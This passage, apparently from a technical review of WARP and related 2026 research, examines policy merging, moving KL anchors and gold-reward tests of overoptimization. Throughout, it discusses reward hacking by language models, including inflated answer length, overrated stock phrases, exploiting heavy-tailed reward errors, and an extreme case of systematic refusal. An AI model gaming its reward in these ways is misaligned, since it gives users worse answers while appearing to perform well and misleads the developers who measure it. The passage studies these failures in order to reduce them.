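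It is less clear whether Gemma 4 was trained with WARP. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a post-training approach "similar" to Gemma 3's, plus a mode in which the model reasons before it answers. The post-training section doesn't mention WARP or model merging, so the developers may have kept the method, changed it or dropped it.

### Merging policies in 2026

WARP merges policies trained for the same reward, but much of the later work merges specialists to combine their skills in one model. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company's self-hosted model that needed reinforcement learning in three domains. Training on all three at once made the model worse at following instructions, because the model relaxed strict constraints while optimizing the other rewards. Long training on a single domain damaged its general abilities. The developers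 therefore trained three specialists from one SFT model and merged them with SLERP in two stages, using different coefficients for different groups of weights. They describe this as SLERP "of model weights". If they applied it to the full weights rather than to task vectors, it probably behaved much like LERP, as it did in the WARP experiments.

How much each specialist loses in such a merge seems to depend on how it was trained. In *Enough is as good as a feast*, researchers merged specialists in mathematics, coding and instruction following with TIES, a method that reduces conflicts between task vectors. Supervised models lost 28.7% of their instruction-following score, while models trained with three different reinforcement learning algorithms lost between 0.3% and 2.6%. The pattern held for other base models of 3 to 24 billion parameters. This is encouraging for WARP, although keeping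 a specialist's score is easier than beating both original policies.

In *CHORUS*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared merging with other ways to combine policies. Their models write testbenches, which are programs that feed inputs to a chip design to check how it behaves. The reward comes from a simulator that measures how much of the design the inputs exercise, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. The researchers took three checkpoints from successive stages of the same supervised training and trained each with the same reinforcement learning. The three policies had similar pass rates but succeeded on different designs.

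| Method | Pass rate with simulator feedback |
|---|---|
| Best single policy | 85.8% |
| Average of the three policies' weights | 86.7% |
| Distillation from the other two policies | 88.0% |
| Best policy for each design, chosen in hindsight | 90.8% |

Averaging produced a small gain of four more passes in 415 trials, which could be due to chance because Zhang and colleagues trained each configuration only once. The advantage was larger when the models had to succeed on the first draft, without feedback from the simulator. The averaged model then passed 79.5% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the policy trained from the strongest checkpoint.

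Distillation did better with feedback. One of the policies trained for only 100 more updates, after the 1,000 that each had already received, and learned from whichever of the other two did better on a given prompt. A hundred more updates of ordinary reinforcement learning left the same policy at 85.1%, slightly worse than before. So weight averaging takes little compute, but it isn't necessarily the best way to combine skills. Zhang and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, so their results don't bear directly on WARP's trade-off between reward and drift.

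Merging can also produce a better anchor. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, applied merging to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without reinforcement learning. DPO also keeps the policy near a reference model. When developers repeat DPO in rounds, they usually use the policy from one round as the reference for the next, so any errors it has learned carry over. Fu and Xue instead merged the policies from all rounds so far to make the next reference. This resembles WARP's moving anchor, except that the anchor changes once per round and the method learns how much weight to give each past policy.

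They trained Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds and deliberately reversed 10% of the preference labels. Ordinary iterative DPO peaked in the second round and got worse in the third. With the merged reference, the final policy's answers beat the SFT model's 68.4% of the time, and 58.7% of the time on prompts from a different dataset, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. The win rate fell to 63.0% when nearly all the merging weight went to one past policy, and to 64.8% when the weights were almost equal.

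Fu and Xue also scored the answers with a reward model they call "gold". But they had used the same model to choose the preferred answers for the later rounds of training, so it was not an independent check in the sense Gao and colleagues intended.

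## Does WARP limit overoptimization?

WARP could raise the proxy reward without making the answers any better. Ramé and colleagues found that WARP earned more proxy reward than ordinary RLHF at the same KL. They had no gold reward, so they could not directly measure whether WARP achieves higher true quality before reward hacking sets in.

Ramé and colleagues trained against their largest reward model. This was a sensible way to get a good policy, since larger proxies withstand more optimization, but it left any remaining hacking unmeasured. They warn that their reward model matches human preferences well only at low KL and that policies further from the SFT model can hack it, so they added the preference comparisons and benchmarks.

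### Why merging might help

Two runs may exploit different errors in the reward model. For example, one run may learn a stock phrase that the reward model overrates, while the other does not. Merging the runs dilutes such an exploit. If each task vector combines a short part common to all runs with a long part specific to its own run, as suggested earlier, then merging two runs evenly with SLERP doubles the size of the common part relative to each specific part. Merging M runs evenly increases this relative size by a factor of M.

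After LITI with η = 0.3, the model keeps 21% of the weight change behind the stock phrase and 42% of the change that both runs share. Behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the weights, so the model might drop the phrase altogether or still use it often. The argument resembles the one for WARM, where averaging reward models suppressed features that few of them had learned.

LITI may also help by letting a developer move the policy back to low KL, where the reward model is most reliable. WARP's front was above the training runs there too, and this is the most trustworthy part of the proxy evidence.

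Only the preference comparisons measure the quality of conversational answers independently of the reward model, and WARP scored higher in them than a single run with a moving anchor. If WARP's gains in reward had come only from reward hacking, an outside judge would probably not have preferred its answers, unless the judge shared the reward model's biases.

### Why it might not

The same arithmetic hurts WARP when the runs share an exploit. All the runs in an iteration use the same reward model, so if it overrates long answers, each run will probably learn to write them. The exploit then becomes part of what the task vectors have in common, and merging strengthens it along with any real improvements.

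A higher reward at the same KL could therefore come partly from more efficient reward hacking. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty measurably raised only the proxy reward, and WARP's plots can't rule out the same pattern.

### Longer answers at the same KL

Ramé and colleagues looked for one shared exploit, longer answers, and found that length increased with KL. The trend was stronger when they repeated the procedure, and at the same KL, answers from the third iteration were longer than those from the first. Two policies with equal KL can therefore have hacked the reward to different degrees, and length may explain part of the difference in their rewards.

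Longer answers can also be better, and the preference scores did rise up to the third iteration. They then stopped rising, while the proxy reward kept increasing in the fourth and fifth. This pattern is consistent with the start of overoptimization, but the differences between these scores are small enough to be noise. The earlier gains are also uncertain, because automated judges can favour long answers. The benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 adjusts its win rates for length, but Ramé and colleagues report no such adjustment.

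They did test a remedy. In one run from the SFT model, they changed the reward to

r(x, y) − 0.0005 · len(y),

where len(y) is the length of the answer, presumably in tokens. At this rate, 320 extra tokens cost 0.16, which is the gap between the levels where the two fixed-anchor runs stopped improving. The penalized run wrote much shorter answers. Merging it with an ordinary run reduced the length bias as well as improving the front.

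This result is more reassuring than the main plots, because extra length can't explain a reward gain that comes with shorter answers. But a penalty like this works only against biases that developers have noticed and can measure.

The loss of variety at higher KL is another warning sign. It could come from hacking, since a policy that has learned a high-scoring formula will repeat it, or from a policy settling on good answers. Later iterations of WARP reach higher KL and probably lose more variety, unless the developer uses LITI to move back to lower KL. Ramé and colleagues warn that, in the extreme, a model may systematically refuse to answer.

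### How much protection does low KL give?

WARP treats low KL as a sign of safety, but how safe a low-KL policy is depends on the reward model's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error. It shows that a KL penalty can fail completely if X is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a huge error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the error grows.

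As an invented example, suppose the SFT model produces an answer with an error above t with probability 1/t³. For t = 1,000, that is one answer in a billion. A policy that raises the probability to one in a thousand gains at least about 1 in average proxy reward, with a KL of only 0.013. If t = 1,000,000 and the policy raises the probability to one in a million, the same gain requires a KL of about 0.00003. The policy then answers almost exactly as before, so true quality hardly changes.

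This trick requires more KL when the tail is light. If the probability of an error above t is e⁻ᵗ, the same gain requires a KL of about 1, however large t is. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has a light tail but no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens. They note that real errors probably aren't independent of quality.

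"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on random text and on answers from a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. The paper also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. The highest-scoring text it found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model was very unlikely to write it. A policy that used this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model, and its average score would rise by about 0.02.

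If the reward model used for WARP is similar, a policy can't exploit it enormously at a tiny KL. But WARP's policies reach larger KLs. The comparison of η values, for instance, covered KLs on both sides of 65. With the light tail in the example, a KL of 65 can raise the average error from 1 to about 70. So even with light tails, substantial ordinary reward hacking is possible at the KLs WARP allows.

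*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a compatible result. With a penalty of strength β, the best possible policy raises the reward it optimizes by exactly β times its Jeffreys divergence from the starting model, which is the sum of the KL in both directions. When that reward is a proxy, the outcome departs further from the ideal as the proxy's error grows and the penalty weakens. The paper also proves that combining several reward models reduces hacking. This supports averaging reward models, as in WARM, but WARP averages policies that all learned from one reward model.

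### A gold-reward test of moving back

No one appears to have published a gold-reward test of the full WARP procedure. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi came closest in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). They tested LITI restarts, but without a moving anchor or merged runs.

The researchers trained a 410-million-parameter policy over four rounds of RLHF. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of its answers, and the researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter proxy reward model. They compared three starting points for the next policy: the SFT model, the previous policy, and a LITI mix of the previous policy and the weights it had started from. Nearly all results cover eight random seeds.

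Policies overoptimized severely in the first round, with gold scores turning negative beyond a KL of about 200. Policies that continued from the previous round's policy never recovered, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. LITI improved steadily from round to round but never matched restarting from the SFT model each time, and it did not recover the runs that had overoptimized most.

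Moving part of the way back with LITI gave some protection, though less than restarting from the SFT model. LITI did better with a larger proxy of 160 million parameters, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that with more rounds it might match or overtake the restarts. The larger proxy is also closer to WARP's setup.

Their set-up was easier than WARP's because they retrained the reward model every round on the latest policy's answers, which could correct errors that the policy had exploited. WARP keeps the same reward model throughout. But their set-up was also harder, because they used a KL penalty of only 0.0001 and did a single run per round, with nothing to dilute that run's exploits. The experiment therefore doesn't show how LITI would perform after WARP's first two stages.

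### Do moving anchors invite hacking?

WARP's anchor loses its connection to the SFT model within a few hundred steps. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, studied a compromise that keeps the connection. Their penalty is

β [α · KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1 − α) · KL(π ‖ π_t)],

where π₀ is the initial model and π_t is the current policy, before the next update. This is equivalent to using a single anchor whose probabilities are proportional to π₀^α · π_t^(1−α). With α = 0.1, an answer with a probability of 1% under the initial model and 8% under the current policy gets about 6.5%, before rescaling.

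On a helpfulness task, lowering α improved performance but made answers longer. At α = 0, with no tie to the initial model, the policy hacked the reward. Its answers were needlessly long, and 8% of them lacked the marker that ends an answer.

This raises a concern about WARP but does not test it directly. WARP's anchor lags about a hundred steps behind the policy, so it restrains the policy more than an anchor at π_t does, and LITI pulls the weights back toward the initialization after each iteration. Within a run, however, WARP's penalty also does not stay tied to the initial model.

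Keeping a small tie seems to do little harm to performance. On three tasks with Qwen2-7B, He and colleagues found that their algorithm, DAR, beat the initial model in 92.4% of comparisons on average, against 85.2% for GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. GPT-4 Turbo judged the comparisons, and a different model supplied the training signal. In a separate experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, DAR scored 8.54 on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench, against 8.43 for GRPO. Longer answers can't explain that gain, because DAR's were about 13% shorter.

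DAR's reward-KL plots are less convincing because their horizontal axis shows the weighted mix of the two KL terms. With a small α, this mix mostly measures distance from the current policy, so a point on the left of the plot may still be far from the initial model.

Other work favours moving the anchor. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that reward models are more accurate where the reward is flat, meaning that small changes to the policy's weights barely affect it. If true quality varies smoothly between similar answers, a sudden jump in the proxy reward must be an error, and flat regions contain fewer such jumps.

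In experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, periodically resetting the anchor to a more recent policy led training to flatter regions, where the reward model was more accurate. Directly penalizing large gradients worked even better, and it beat an ordinary KL penalty across the experiments. WARP could reduce reward hacking in a similar way, since averaging weights can also lead to flatter regions.

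However, Ackermann and colleagues do not show that their method avoids flat regions where the reward is wrong throughout. A bias towards length could create such a region, since each extra sentence might add only a little reward, with no sudden jump to reveal the error. Their proof also assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose from a fixed set of tokens.

Zhang and Ba tested an EMA anchor like WARP's, but mainly on tasks with answers that a program can check. On search tasks, their WARP baseline averaged only 10.6% accuracy, while an EMA anchor with a token-level penalty reached 34.8% and GRPO reached 31.2%. In mathematics, the EMA anchor also raised the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts, so the moving anchor doesn't seem to have narrowed the model's range of solutions. These tests measure how well the policy learns from a reliable reward,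 so they provide little evidence about hacking of a learned reward model.

### Merging inside the reward model

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) used merging to improve the reward model instead of the policy, and tracked proxy and gold rewards. They made eight copies, called experts, of the feed-forward layers in a small language model. One expert processed every token, and a router chose among the other seven. After training the model on preference data, they merged the experts into a single reward model that runs as fast as an ordinary one.

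The main comparison used TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. With an ordinary reward model, the gold reward rose early and then collapsed while the proxy reward kept rising. With the merged reward model, the gold reward also fell after its peak but ended much higher. The best version of the merged model generally beat WARM and three ways of combining separate reward models' scores. GPT-4.1 nano preferred answers from the policy trained with this version in 36.4% of comparisons and answers from the policy trained with the ordinary reward model in 21.3%. The rest were ties.

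Merging the experts wasn't always better than leaving them separate. When the router used six experts per token, the merged model's gold reward reached a higher peak but then declined, while the unmerged model's generally kept rising. A plot of proxy reward alone would not show this difference.

Fu and Xue note that averaging reward models can still fail when the models share biases. Their own check has a related weakness, because they trained the 13-billion-parameter gold model on the same preference data as the proxies. If those data favour long answers, the gold model and the proxies can both learn that bias, and the gold reward will then rise when the policy exploits it instead of revealing the hacking.
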